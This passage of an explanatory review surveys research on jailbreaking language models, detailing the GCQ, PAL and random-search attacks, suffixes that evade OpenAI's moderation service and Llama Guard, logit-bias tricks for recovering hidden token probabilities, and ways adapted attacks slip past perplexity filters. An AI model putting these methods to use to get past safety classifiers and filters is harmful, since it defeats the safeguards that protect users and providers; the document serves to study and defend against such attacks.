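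Secrecy therefore helps the defender by about a third of a percentage point in this example. Across all nine attacks and both datasets, it helped in 11 of 18 cases, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose among the attacks, secrecy helped by 0.18 points on ImageNet and not at all on CIFAR-10. Fenaux and colleagues stress that disclosure can hurt the defender even when it reveals so little. But the harm is very small, and a developer could avoid it only by running an undefended model some of the time, which few would want to do. The study doesn't cover language models or the secrecy of a defence's details, which could matter more.

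It also leaves out query-based attacks, on the grounds that rate limits can largely counter them. PubDef makes a similar assumption. Fenaux and colleagues place an attacker who can query the target in the second kind of game, because the attacker can observe the deployed model and respond to it. Such an attacker does not need to guess whether the proxy matches.

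## Building the attack on the target itself (February 2024)

An attacker who can query the target doesn't have to guess which proxy resembles it. In February 2024, two groups published attacks based on this idea that worked on commercial language models. Hayase and colleagues, from the University of Washington, ETH Zurich and Google DeepMind, posted theirs on 19 February, and it appeared at NeurIPS later that year. Sitawarin and colleagues developed the other, PAL.

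Hayase and colleagues wanted to do two things that transfer attacks could not: make a commercial model produce an exact string, and attack systems with no public counterpart, such as a company's private safety classifier.

### Greedy Coordinate Query

Their main attack, Greedy Coordinate Query (GCQ), is a modification of GCG. GCG holds one suffix at a time and replaces it every round. GCQ holds a buffer of the best prompts it has found but not yet tried to improve. In the main experiment the buffer had 128 places, and each round went as follows:

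1. Take the prompt with the lowest loss from the buffer.
2. Make 8,192 variations of it, each with a random token placed at a random position.
3. Compute the loss of every variation on a proxy model and keep the 32 with the lowest.
4. Compute the loss of those 32 on the target. If one of them beats the worst prompt in the buffer, it takes that prompt's place.

Only the fourth step queries the target, because the proxy runs on the attacker's own computer. If none of the 32 variations improves on the current prompt, the buffer lets the next round start from the second-best prompt instead.

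The buffer also lets the search abandon bad candidates early. The loss is a sum with one term for each token of the target text, and no term can be negative, so the running total never goes down. Suppose the tea shop's customer wants the reply to begin "Here you are", and the worst prompt in the buffer has a loss of 4.0. If a new candidate gives "Here" a probability of 0.01, the first term alone is 4.61. The candidate cannot enter the buffer whatever the other two terms are, so the search skips them. Hayase and colleagues estimate that this cut the cost of the attack by about 30%. Stopping early helped because they had to use a workaround to recover OpenAI's scores one token at a time, which made long target texts expensive.

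The search edits tokens, but users normally send text. The search might place "tea" and "pot" side by side as two tokens, but the provider's software could convert the resulting text, "teapot", into one. Hayase and colleagues therefore turned each candidate into text and back into tokens before scoring it. They did the same for the proxy, which splits text into tokens differently from OpenAI's models.

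The search starts with a prompt that fills the 20 available tokens with copies of the target text. The start of the first copy is cut off if it doesn't fit. For the target "Here you are", the prompt is "you are" followed by six full copies.

### Exact strings with a proxy as filter

Hayase and colleagues tested the general idea on open models from the Vicuna family, using the exact strings from AdvBench. They kept the GCG procedure but took the gradients from a proxy and the loss from the target. The attack worked best when the two models were close in size. Vicuna 13B was a good proxy for attacking Vicuna 33B but a poor one for attacking Vicuna 7B, and Vicuna 7B was a poor proxy for attacking either of the larger models. The budget was as large as in a standard GCG run, and nearly 400 times the one they set for attacking a commercial model.

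The commercial target was GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a version of GPT-3.5 that continues a text instead of holding a conversation. The proxy was Mistral 7B, a base model with no safety training. It served only as a filter, so it only had to estimate roughly which substitutions made the string more likely. Mistral would have been a poor choice for a transfer attack, since a prompt that works on a model with no tendency to refuse may do nothing to overcome another model's refusals.

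GCQ produced 79.6% of the 574 strings for at most 10 cents each, and 86.0% for at most 20 cents each. The limit was $1 per string, and the whole experiment cost $80, or about 14 cents per string.

The attack succeeded on 97.9% of strings of 20 tokens or fewer, which fit inside the prompt, but much less often on longer ones. The researchers reran the 39 longer strings that had failed, using 40-token prompts and a $2 limit, and all 39 succeeded at an average cost of 41 cents. They give two possible explanations for the original failures. A 20-token prompt can't hold a full copy of a longer string, so the search starts from a worse place, and it may also have too few tokens to work with. Doubling the prompt length removes both problems, so the rerun doesn't show which of them mattered.

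The starting prompts produced 161 of the 574 strings, or 28%, before any search took place, because the model tends to continue a repetition. The search was still responsible for most of the 86.0% success rate, but it needed a starting prompt that was already close. When Hayase and colleagues started from random tokens instead, on the first 20 strings in the set, the search succeeded on only 2. Twenty strings are a small sample, but a full search from a random start seems to have done worse than a good starting prompt with no search.

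The researchers see this as a sign that attacks on language models are immature. With image classifiers, rerunning an attack from a different starting perturbation usually changes the success rate by only a few percentage points.

It also limits what we can conclude from the experiment about safety training. A text-completion model tends to repeat a phrase that appears several times in its input, but a chatbot trained to answer questions may not. The 86.0% is good evidence that an attacker can cheaply control the output of a text-completion model, but weaker evidence of how easily the same search would stop a chatbot from refusing.

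### Searching without a proxy

Hayase and colleagues designed a second search that uses only the target's loss, for cases where no useful proxy exists. Because GCG already takes a lot of computation, they changed how the search allocates its evaluations instead of just drawing GCG's candidates at random.

GCG spreads its 512 candidates over all positions in the suffix, or about 26 per position in a 20-token suffix. The new search first changes one token at each position, each in a separate copy of the suffix, and finds which change lowers the loss most. It then tries more tokens at that position only.

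Suppose the tea shop's customer adds a 20-token note to the request for a poem, and the loss is 4.71. The search makes 20 copies of the note, each with one token changed at a different position, and computes the loss for each. Most of the losses are close to 4.71 or higher, but the copy with a new seventh token has a loss of 4.5. The search then tries 80 more tokens in seventh place. The best gives a loss of 4.2, and that note goes into the next round. The round took 20 + 80 = 100 loss evaluations, compared with 512 for GCG, but it tried 81 tokens at the position that looked most promising. The figure of 80 is illustrative. According to the paper, the second batch can be much smaller than GCG's without lowering the success rate.

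Trying one random token is a crude test of a position, since a good position can look bad if the token is a poor one. But the test uses few resources, and the search repeats it every round with different tokens.

Evaluating the loss once can take several requests to the provider. If the provider scores only one target token per request, "Here you are" takes three requests per evaluation, and the round in the example could take up to 300.

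On Vicuna 7B, the new search with gradients reached the same success rate as GCG with about half the loss evaluations. Without gradients, it still beat the original GCG by about 30%, apparently also in loss evaluations. So most of the improvement came from choosing positions well, though gradients were still useful. Sitawarin and colleagues found something similar when they improved GCG in other ways. On Llama 2 7B, after 1,000 rounds, their version succeeded 94% of the time with gradients and 78% with random candidates, while the original GCG succeeded 56% of the time with gradients.

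These were long runs on models the researchers ran themselves. Even with a 30% improvement, a method that needs up to 256,000 evaluations would far exceed the budget GCQ had on GPT-3.5. Hayase and colleagues do not report running the proxy-free search on GPT-3.5.

### Two safety classifiers

Hayase and colleagues got their most practical proxy-free results against safety classifiers. Their main target was text-moderation-007, the model behind OpenAI's moderation service, which had no obvious public equivalent to use as a proxy. The attacker adds a suffix to a harmful text and succeeds if the service doesn't flag the result in any category. The loss was the sum of the service's category scores, so the attack didn't require knowing the thresholds for the flags.

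A classifier is a convenient target because it returns its scores at once, so the attack doesn't have to go through a target text token by token. The service was also free, though rate-limited, and accepted 32 texts per request, so a single request could test 32 suffixes.

When the researchers made a separate 20-token suffix for each text, 91.4% of the texts escaped all flags after 10 rounds, and all of them did within 50 requests. With 5-token suffixes, the rate was 83.8% after 10 rounds, and reaching 100% took 500 requests. The baseline for these figures is about 34%, because OpenAI's service did not flag 197 of the 574 texts even without a suffix.

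They also looked for a universal suffix, one that would work on any text. They optimised it on 20 of the strings and tested it on the other 554. Each round tried 32 suffixes on each of the 20 strings, which took 20 requests. After 100 rounds, or 2,000 requests, a 20-token suffix got 99.2% of the held-out strings past the service, all but four or five. If about a third of the held-out strings would have passed anyway, the suffix still worked on roughly 99% of the rest. A 5-token suffix reached 94.8% but took 40,000 requests.

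The query counts are a little misleading because each request carried 32 texts, so the service scored about 64,000 texts in the 2,000-request run. A provider that counted texts instead of requests would see a much larger attack. Accepting only one text per request would have made the attack 32 times slower under the same rate limit.

The final version of the paper adds an attack on Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier with public weights. Hayase and colleagues report evading it with nearly 100% probability, as they did with OpenAI's service. Real attackers could download Llama Guard and use its gradients, so the result matters mainly as evidence that the method isn't specific to one company's classifier.

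Neither test included a chatbot. In a deployed system, the chatbot also receives the suffix that gets a request past the classifier, and the attack succeeds only if the chatbot then complies. These experiments show how easily an attacker could bypass one of the two safeguards, the classifier, when it returned numerical scores.

### PAL

PAL has the same basic structure as GCQ but relies more on the proxy. It uses the proxy's gradients, starts with a suffix that already works on the proxy, and can retrain the proxy on the target's replies during the attack to make the two more alike near the prompts that matter. Its goal also differs from GCQ's, since Sitawarin and colleagues wanted chat models to comply with a harmful request rather than output an exact string.

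Scoring every candidate in full would also have taken too many queries. The target texts averaged about 18 tokens, and recovering each score took two queries, so with 32 candidates per round, a limit of 25,000 queries would be reached after 21 rounds. PAL therefore drops a candidate as soon as the target model's most likely next token differs from the one in the target text, and keeps only the candidates that match the target text for longest. If one note makes the tea shop's chatbot begin "Sorry" and another makes it begin "Here you go", PAL drops the first after one token and keeps the second.

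PAL's rule can discard a prompt that belongs in the buffer, which GCQ's early stopping never does. A candidate might narrowly fail to make "Here" the most likely first token but make the rest of the phrase almost certain, and so have the lowest loss overall. Sitawarin and colleagues accept this because the rule saves so many queries.

They tested PAL on 50 requests from AdvBench with Vicuna 7B as the proxy, and two people judged each reply. For comparison, they also ran TAP, a relative of PAIR, and RAL, a version of PAL that has no proxy and draws candidates at random. The table gives success rates and the estimated cost of a first success.

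| Attack | Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 4%, $3.85 | 80%, $1.34 | 58%, $1.68 |
| RAL (no proxy) | 26%, $0.60 | not run | not run |
| PAL, fixed proxy | 48%, $1.54 | 78%, $0.24 | 70%, $0.53 |
| PAL, retrained proxy | 42%, $1.93 | 84%, $0.40 | 74%, $0.88 |

The first two TAP success rates come from the TAP paper, where success was judged slightly differently. The Llama 2 costs assume access through an interface like OpenAI's.

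Retraining the proxy raised success slightly on the two versions of GPT-3.5 and lowered it on Llama 2. With 50 requests, each of these differences is two or three requests, so it's unclear whether retraining helps. The proxy itself made a larger difference, 22 points on Llama 2. But RAL was the cheapest attack in that column, since it doesn't run a second model.

To save money, Sitawarin and colleagues did not run RAL on GPT-3.5. As a result, neither of the two February papers reports a proxy-free, score-based attack on a commercial chatbot. Andriushchenko had posted an early version of such an attack in December 2023, and both papers cite it.

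### Random search on a single token

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion published the full version in April 2024, in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*. Their search uses no proxy and no gradients. It changes a few neighbouring tokens at a random place in a 25-token suffix and keeps the change if it raises the log-probability that the reply starts with a chosen word such as "Sure". They allowed up to 10,000 steps per run and up to 10 runs, though one run was usually enough.

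Each evaluation takes little compute because it uses only one token, but a model can output "Sure" and then change the subject or refuse. Andriushchenko and colleagues dealt with this by putting the request inside a handwritten template that sets out how the answer should go. They adapted the template to some of the models, but not to individual requests.

They also used what they call self-transfer, in which the search first finds a suffix for an easy request, then uses it as the starting point for harder requests to the same model. The search still takes its feedback from the target, so this isn't a transfer attack despite the name.

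The table shows how much each part contributed on 50 requests from AdvBench, with GPT-4 judging the replies.

| Model | Template alone | Template and search | Template, search and self-transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | not given | 96% |
| GPT-4o, adapted template | 72% | not given | 100% |

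On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the template alone succeeded every time. On GPT-4o, the standard template succeeded 0% of the time, and adding random search helped very little. The search became effective only after the researchers rewrote the template. The starting point therefore mattered as much as it had for GCQ, but here the best one came from human judgement rather than from mechanically repeating the target text.

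In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) later reimplemented the attack and tested it on 300 requests from another benchmark, HarmBench, with a different judge. It succeeded on 82% of requests to Llama 2 7B and averaged 89% over ten open models, compared with 28% for GCG and 13% for PAIR. The exception was Gemma 7B, at 46%. The search quickly found suffixes that made Gemma's reply begin as intended, but Gemma often refused straight afterwards. Boreiko and colleagues saw this only when they gave Gemma a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) that told it to be safe. The attack therefore works well when other researchers run it, although the original 100% somewhat overstated its success rate, and a single-token score can mislead the search on some models.

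The method could not run on Anthropic's Claude models because Anthropic didn't provide token scores. Andriushchenko and colleagues used transfer instead, sending Claude the template with suffixes they had found on GPT-4. Success rates ranged from 0% on Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus to 100% on Claude 2.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet.

### Defences that only break transfer

Hayase and colleagues conclude that "defenses that rely exclusively on breaking transferability will not be effective". They infer this from their attacks and did not test a defence of that kind. Their cheap attack on GPT-3.5 used a proxy, so such a defence might have interfered with it.

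But GCQ makes its final choices using the target's own loss, so a defence that made the proxy useless would only slow the search down. The 32 variations the proxy ranks highest would be no better than 32 drawn at random, and GCQ would become a random search on the target. If the proxy's choices became worse than random, the attacker could stop using it.

It is unclear how much slower the attack would be without the proxy, because nobody seems to have run GCQ on GPT-3.5 with the filter removed. The closest comparison is between PAL and RAL on Llama 2, where removing the proxy cut success within 25,000 queries from 48% to 26%. A defence that made every attacker's proxy useless would help, but the attack would still succeed on about a quarter of requests. A model can also work as a filter even if attacks transfer poorly from it, as Mistral 7B's role in the GPT-3.5 attack suggests.

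Other evidence comes closer to a direct test. Andriushchenko and colleagues' search used no proxy that a defence could disrupt, and it raised the attack success rate on GPT-4 Turbo from 28% to 96%. The PubDef experiments tested a transfer defence for image classifiers against a query-based attack. The defence slowed the attack compared with no defence, but the classifier still lost most of its accuracy within 1,000 queries. A defence against transfer may therefore give a little protection against query-based attacks as a side effect, which is consistent with the word "exclusively" in the conclusion.

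Query access doesn't guarantee success either. R2D2 is a language model whose developers trained it against GCG suffixes. Using their standard template, random search and self-transfer, Andriushchenko and colleagues succeeded only 12% of the time on R2D2. They then switched to a template built around a worked example, which succeeded 90% of the time before any search and 100% with it. The scores they got from querying R2D2 contributed little until they noticed what it had been trained on and changed the template.

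Sitawarin and colleagues were less definite about transfer defences. In the PAL paper they list training against likely transfer attacks, citing PubDef, as one of several possible ways to protect language models, and say it isn't clear that any of them would work. Their doubt is compatible with Hayase and colleagues' conclusion, but that conclusion is better supported for the attacker it was based on, who can read the target's scores and run hundreds or thousands of evaluations. The February papers contain no evidence about an attacker who sees only replies or refusals.

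### Noisy scores

One limitation Hayase and colleagues list is that OpenAI's log-probabilities for the same prompt could vary, even with every setting fixed. When they sent one prompt 1,000 times, its loss had a standard deviation of 0.068. The losses of the best and worst prompts in the buffer usually differed by at least 3, so the noise rarely affected which prompts were kept, and the researchers did not correct for it. The moderation scores varied even less.

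The noise also meant that a prompt that worked once might fail later. Hayase and colleagues retried every successful prompt on GPT-3.5, and 519 produced the string again. They call this about 90%, but that is the share of all 574 strings, including those on which the search had failed. The share of successful prompts that worked again was probably higher.

Andriushchenko and colleagues saw the same instability in GPT-4 Turbo and thought it made their search less effective, though the search still reached a 96% success rate. The accidental noise in OpenAI's models was evidently too small to protect them as deliberate noise had protected image classifiers in the PubDef experiments.

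### Perplexity filters

A second limit is that the prompts look strange. Swapping tokens at random produces text that nobody would write, and a developer can screen for that by measuring perplexity, which says how improbable a text is according to a language model. For a text of $n$ tokens,

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big)$$

If a model gives the four words "a pot of tea" probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.25, their perplexity is about 4.5. Four unrelated tokens with a probability of 0.0001 each have a perplexity of 10,000. A perplexity filter rejects any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold. A windowed filter checks short stretches of the prompt separately, so that a long, normal request can't hide a short, strange suffix.

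Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested plain and windowed perplexity filters soon after GCG appeared. They set the threshold just high enough to let through every AdvBench request without an adversarial suffix. The filters caught nearly all GCG suffixes on five open models, but the windowed filter also rejected about 9% of ordinary instructions, and the plain one about 6%. Jain and colleagues considered these rates too high for a filter that blocks prompts outright, and suggested using perplexity to decide which prompts to examine more closely.

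Jain and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack, adding perplexity to the loss so that GCG would optimise for suffixes that were both effective and natural. But by the time 20% of the suffixes got past the windowed filter, the attack worked no better than sending the request without a suffix. They suggested that filters might be stronger for text than they had been for images, because text is much harder to optimise, but left open whether better search methods would change that.

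Boreiko and colleagues built a filter from counts of neighbouring token pairs in a trillion-token collection, and set it to accept 99.9% of normal text. It stopped almost all the unadapted suffixes from GCG and from Andriushchenko and colleagues' random search. They then changed the random search to draw substitutions from the 100,000 most common pairs and accept only those that pass the filter. Its average success rate over the ten models fell only from 89% to 82%, and the adapted GCG's was 24%, down from 28%.

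This weakens the case for the filter as a defence against query-based attacks in particular, because the random search needs no gradients and an attacker with only token scores could adapt it in the same way. However, the experiment gave the attacker full knowledge of the filter, and a company could keep those details secret. An attacker would then have to use extra queries to work out from rejections what the filter allows.

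The filter worked better on some models than on others. On Llama 2 7B, it cut the attack's success rate from 82% to 63%. When Boreiko and colleagues tightened the filter to accept only 95% of normal text, getting the attack above 25% was difficult, but few companies would reject one ordinary message in twenty. The errors would also affect some users more than others. Even the lenient version, built from mostly English text, rejected 69% of test requests in Finnish and 29% in German, though none in Chinese.

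They also tried the filter that Jain and colleagues had used, in which the model under attack measures perplexity itself. The adapted random search did as well against this filter as against the pair-counting one, succeeding on 62% of a set of 50 requests, but it needed about four and a half times as much computing. Boreiko and colleagues argue that this kind of filter gives a false sense of security, because testers with limited computing can mistake an attack that needs more for an impossible one. The filter still benefits a company whose attackers pay by the query, because it makes attacks more expensive.

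Attacks that produce readable text avoid the problem. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google's team tested perplexity thresholds against prompt injections in emails. The thresholds worked extremely well against an attack that produced gibberish but poorly against one that produced ordinary language. The team also expected false alarms on code, web addresses and mathematics, which naturally have high perplexity. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), an automatic attack called BEAST raised the average perplexity of only 9 of 21 sample inputs, and ordinary inputs varied so much that no single threshold would have separated them from the attacked ones. The researchers concluded that perplexity filtering isn't practical as the only defence but could support others.

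GCQ's suffixes would probably fail a perplexity filter as published. A similarly restricted version might well pass, given how little the adapted random search lost, but nobody appears to have built one.

### Old models and withdrawn scores

The models in these experiments are old. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company shut down text-moderation-007 in October 2025 and replaced it with a newer moderation model. It scheduled GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct and the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo for shutdown on 28 September 2026, and the version of GPT-4o that Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked for 23 October 2026. The prices and success rates apply to the safeguards of 2023 and 2024, and current models may be much harder to attack.

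The methods also depend on numerical feedback. GCQ, PAL and the single-token search all need log-probabilities from a language model, and the attack on OpenAI's moderation service needs the service's category scores. Sitawarin and colleagues considered whether providers should stop returning log-probabilities. They thought this would make the interfaces much less useful to developers and wouldn't stop attacks such as PAIR and TAP, which work from the model's replies.

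OpenAI had already made a smaller change by the time Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote up their attack. Logit bias, a setting that lets users make a chosen token more likely, no longer affected the log-probabilities OpenAI reported. GCQ and PAL had used that setting to recover hidden scores, so Andriushchenko and colleagues describe both attacks as ineffective on OpenAI's models. Their own search still worked because it needed only one token's score, and the template could usually get that token among the 20 whose scores OpenAI still returned.

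## When providers hid token probabilities (2023 to 2024)

Providers had added log-probabilities and logit bias to their programming interfaces (APIs) to help ordinary developers, who might use logit bias to stop a model from writing a particular word. Once researchers built attacks that used these features, API design became partly a security question.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (March 2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used the same two features to copy part of a model rather than jailbreak it. A language model's last layer turns a few thousand internal numbers into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and someone who collects enough of these scores can work out the layer's weights, up to a change of coordinates. For under $20, they recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage. They warned the affected companies before publishing,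 and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. The best-documented reason for restricting scores was therefore to protect the model's weights, and any protection against jailbreaks was a side effect.

### Two changes at OpenAI

At first, an attacker could put the target text at the end of the prompt, ask OpenAI's API for the log-probability of every token in the prompt, and compute the whole loss from that one request. Hayase and colleagues say this option ended around September 2023. The API still returned log-probabilities for the tokens the model generated and for the most likely alternatives at each position (up to five in early 2024).

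That was less useful to an attacker, because the token they want is often not among the top five. The tea shop's chatbot nearly always starts with "Sorry", and its next four most likely first tokens might also begin a refusal. But the customer could use logit bias to push "Here" into the top five and read its probability there. In March 2024, OpenAI closed this loophole too, by no longer applying the bias to the reported list.

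### Undoing a known bias

The loophole worked because the attacker chose the bias and could therefore correct for it. A model first gives every token a raw score, called a logit. To get probabilities, it raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the total. Adding a bias $b$ to one token's logit multiplies that token's weight by $e^b$ and leaves the other weights alone, so

$$p_{\text{biased}} = \frac{e^{b}\,p_{\text{true}}}{e^{b}\,p_{\text{true}} + 1 - p_{\text{true}}}$$

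Solving for the true probability gives the formula that Hayase and colleagues used:

$$p_{\text{true}} = \frac{p_{\text{biased}}}{e^{b}(1-p_{\text{biased}}) + p_{\text{biased}}}$$

Suppose the customer gives "Here" a bias of 5 and the API reports a probability of 0.5. Since $e^5$ is about 148.4, the true probability is 0.5 / (148.4 × 0.5 + 0.5), or about 0.0067. The first token therefore adds about 5.0 to the loss.

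If the bias is too small, "Here" stays out of the top five, and if it is too large, the reported probability is so close to 1 that rounding destroys the information. With a bias of 20, the API would report about 0.9999997 in this example. Hayase and colleagues avoided both problems by setting the bias to $-\log$ of the probability found for an earlier prompt in the previous round. Each new prompt differed from the earlier one by a single token, so the probabilities were usually similar, and when they are, the reported figure is close to 0.5. This method worked more than 99% of the time.

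### Why long target texts cost more

OpenAI's API accepted only one set of biases per reply, and a bias that suits the first token of the target text may not suit the second. Hayase and colleagues therefore made a separate request for each target token, adding the earlier target tokens to the prompt. Scoring "Here you are" takes three requests: the prompt with a bias on "Here", the prompt followed by "Here" with a bias on "you", and the prompt followed by "Here you" with a bias on "are".

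For a prompt of $p$ tokens and a target text of $t$ tokens, this takes $pt + t(t+1)/2$ tokens in total. Under the old system, one request of about $p + t$ tokens was enough. The table compares the two totals for a 20-token prompt.

| Length of target text | Tokens per loss, old system | Tokens per loss, with the workaround |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 23 | 66 |
| 20 | 40 | 610 |
| 40 | 60 | 1,620 |

By this count, the 2023 change made scoring a 20-token string about 15 times as expensive. GCQ still cost only about 14 cents per string, so the attack remained affordable.

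### Recovering scores from the model's choices

After March 2024, the bias still affected which token the model wrote, so an attacker could use it to recover the hidden scores. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) had already described a method, which sets the model to always write its most likely token and then searches for the smallest bias that puts a chosen token first.

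Suppose "Sorry" has a probability of 0.90 and "Here" has 0.0067. The customer adds a bias of 4 to "Here", and the reply still starts with "Sorry". It starts with "Here" at a bias of 6 and again at 5, but with "Sorry" at 4.5 and 4.75. The tipping point is therefore between 4.75 and 5, and further tries would narrow it to 4.9, the natural logarithm of 0.90/0.0067. The customer can then calculate the ratio of the two probabilities, even though the API reported neither.

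This kind of search needs many queries. In tests by Carlini and colleagues, it took 10 queries per token, while one query with log-probabilities revealed the scores of four tokens. Their best method without log-probabilities needed only 3.7 queries per token, but it achieved this by working on many tokens at once. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) estimated that recovering the probabilities of all 100,000 tokens in a vocabulary would take 800,000 calls without log-probabilities and 20,000 with them.

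A jailbreak search needs the score of only one token at each position in the target text, not the whole vocabulary, so the attacker would make roughly ten requests per position instead of one or two. Hayase and colleagues wrote that GCQ was still possible in May 2024 but would be "significantly more expensive", which seems more accurate than Andriushchenko and colleagues' description of it as ineffective. If the whole attack became ten times as expensive, the average cost per string would rise from 14 cents to about $1.40. Nobody seems to have published such a run.

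Carlini and colleagues also showed that a customer could recover token probabilities even if an API reported only the most likely token's log-probability and allowed no bias except −1. The customer can apply that bias to "Here" and watch the most likely token, "Sorry". Lowering the probability of "Here" raises that of "Sorry" slightly, from 0.900 to about 0.904, and the customer can calculate the original probability of "Here" from the size of the rise. This takes about one query per token, though the result is less precise.

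Removing logit bias would block all these methods. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover a model's full output without it. Carlini and colleagues suggested a milder restriction that would let developers use logit bias or log-probabilities, but not both in the same request. They estimated this would make their attack about ten times as expensive.

### Bits leaked per query

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, proposed a general formula for how much a provider gives away by revealing more. They treat an attack as an attempt to learn something hidden, $T$, from a series of responses, $Z$. The mutual information $I(Z;T)$ measures how much one response reduces the attacker's uncertainty about $T$, in bits. One bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. If the attacker accepts a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the minimum number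 of queries is

$$N_{\min} = \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I(Z;T)}$$

For an error of 1%, the numerator is $\log_2 100$, or about 6.64. If each response leaks 0.01 bits, the attacker needs at least 664 queries or so. If the provider reveals information that adds half a bit per response, for a total of 0.51, the minimum falls to about 13.

Kaneko and Baldwin tested the formula on seven models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three OLMo 2 models and two Llama 4 models. The attacks were GCG, PAIR and a simple method that keeps paraphrasing the request without using the feedback. Besides jailbreaks, they tried to extract hidden system prompts and to recover text that a model had been trained to forget. Depending on the test, the attacker could see the answer alone or the answer plus token scores, the model's written reasoning, or both.

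For GCG and PAIR, the number of queries was almost exactly inversely proportional to the estimated leakage, so doubling the leakage roughly halved the queries. Paraphrasing didn't follow this pattern, as expected, because it doesn't use the model's output. Kaneko and Baldwin report that attacks took about a thousand queries with the answer alone, about a hundred with token scores added, and a few dozen with the full reasoning. Elsewhere they describe the drop for jailbreaks as "from thousands of queries to tens", but they stopped every attack at 2,000 queries, so the first figure can't be higher than that.

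The formula is less well supported than these results, because it can't be a true minimum for a yes-or-no question. If each response leaks a full bit, the formula requires 6.64 queries for a 1% error, but one reliable answer would be enough. The proof relies on Fano's inequality, a standard result relating error to information, which gives a minimum of only about $0.92/I$ for a question with two equally likely answers. The minimums for the two examples are then about 92 and 2 queries. The ratio between them is unchanged, so the formula may still be a reasonable guide to how much revealing more helps an attacker. It is also valid as a minimum when the secret has many possible values, as a hidden system prompt does.

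The assumptions fit jailbreaks poorly in other ways:

- **The hidden flag.** The theory treats the attacker as guessing a fixed property of the model, but a jailbreak search has to find a text that works. In the experiments, $T$ is whether a reply counts as harmful. Anyone who can read the reply can already judge that, so in principle token scores add no information about it.
- **Independent replies.** Parts of the theory assume that every query leaks information in the same way, independently of the others. In a real search, each prompt builds on earlier results, and a response may reveal more as the search gets closer.
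- **Estimated leakage.** Nobody can observe the mutual information directly. Kaneko and Baldwin trained a small language model to estimate it, using methods that tend to give figures that are too low.

The query counts don't depend on these assumptions, and they are good evidence that attacks on small and mid-sized models need far fewer queries when the attacker sees more. They are weaker evidence about hidden reasoning in commercial products, because the "reasoning" from GPT-4o mini and OLMo 2 was just text the models wrote when asked to think step by step.

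### A higher price for the same weakness

Hiding token probabilities doesn't change the model, so any prompt that would have made it comply still works. An attacker might find that prompt by transfer from another model, by working from the replies, or by copying it from someone else. If the result is a universal jailbreak, the attacker only has to search once, so making the search much harder may not matter much.

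How much protection hiding scores gives therefore depends on what limits the attacker. Raising the number of queries an attack needs from 13 to 664 makes little difference if each one costs a fraction of a cent and nobody monitors them, but a large difference if the provider closes an account after 50 suspicious requests. Hiding scores is a weak defence on its own, but it gives rate limits and monitoring more time to work.

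Hiding token probabilities may help more against attacks that seek an exact string than against those that seek forbidden information. An attacker who only wants the model to comply can use PAIR, which doesn't need the probabilities. Getting an exact string is harder, and Hayase and colleagues left the problem of doing so without log-probabilities to future research.

### What the main APIs return in late 2026

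OpenAI now restricts log-probabilities much more than it did in 2024. Its *Changelog* (2026) records that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, does not support them. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities whenever a model's reasoning is switched on. Developers can't switch reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so those two models never return log-probabilities. They can switch it off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which implies that these models still return log-probabilities when reasoning is off. However, the documentation for AI SDK, a separate programming toolkit, lists log-probabilities as unsupported for GPT-6 and all later models. OpenAI's changelog entry for the release of GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on 17 November mentioned no change to log-probabilities.

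The rule about reasoning predates GPT-6. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers reported getting log-probabilities from several models between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off. Some requests for more than one alternative token failed with a server error.

Google has changed its policy more than once. A Gemini 1.5 user reported in *Get logprobs at output token level* that after three calls the API rejected further requests for log-probabilities, with a message to try again the next day. In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced official support for log-probabilities on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. That October, developers in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* reported that the feature had stopped working on Gemini 2.5 and that they could find no announcement of the change. It later worked on preview versions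 of Gemini 3 and 3.1, until developers in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* began getting an error message.

In 2026, J_Kvt asked on Google's forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, whether the lack of log-probabilities in Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash was a bug. The reply was that this was intended and that Gemini 3 models no longer return them. According to J_Kvt, Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. Anthropic, the third large provider, already offered no log-probabilities when Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked its Claude models in 2024.

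GCQ, PAL and the single-token search therefore can't run as published on GPT-6 Astra or the Gemini 3 models. Neither OpenAI's guide nor the forum reply explains the restriction, so it's unclear whether jailbreaks were a factor. A provider that returns scores from a cheaper model in the same family may also give attackers a good proxy for the flagship, if the two models are similar enough.

Classifier scores have become easier to get. Since June 2026, developers using OpenAI's API have been able to request moderation scores for the input and output in the same response as the model's answer. Hayase and colleagues used this kind of feedback against OpenAI's earlier moderation service. However, the scores come from a tool that OpenAI offers to developers, and don't necessarily reveal anything about the safeguards OpenAI runs on its own models.

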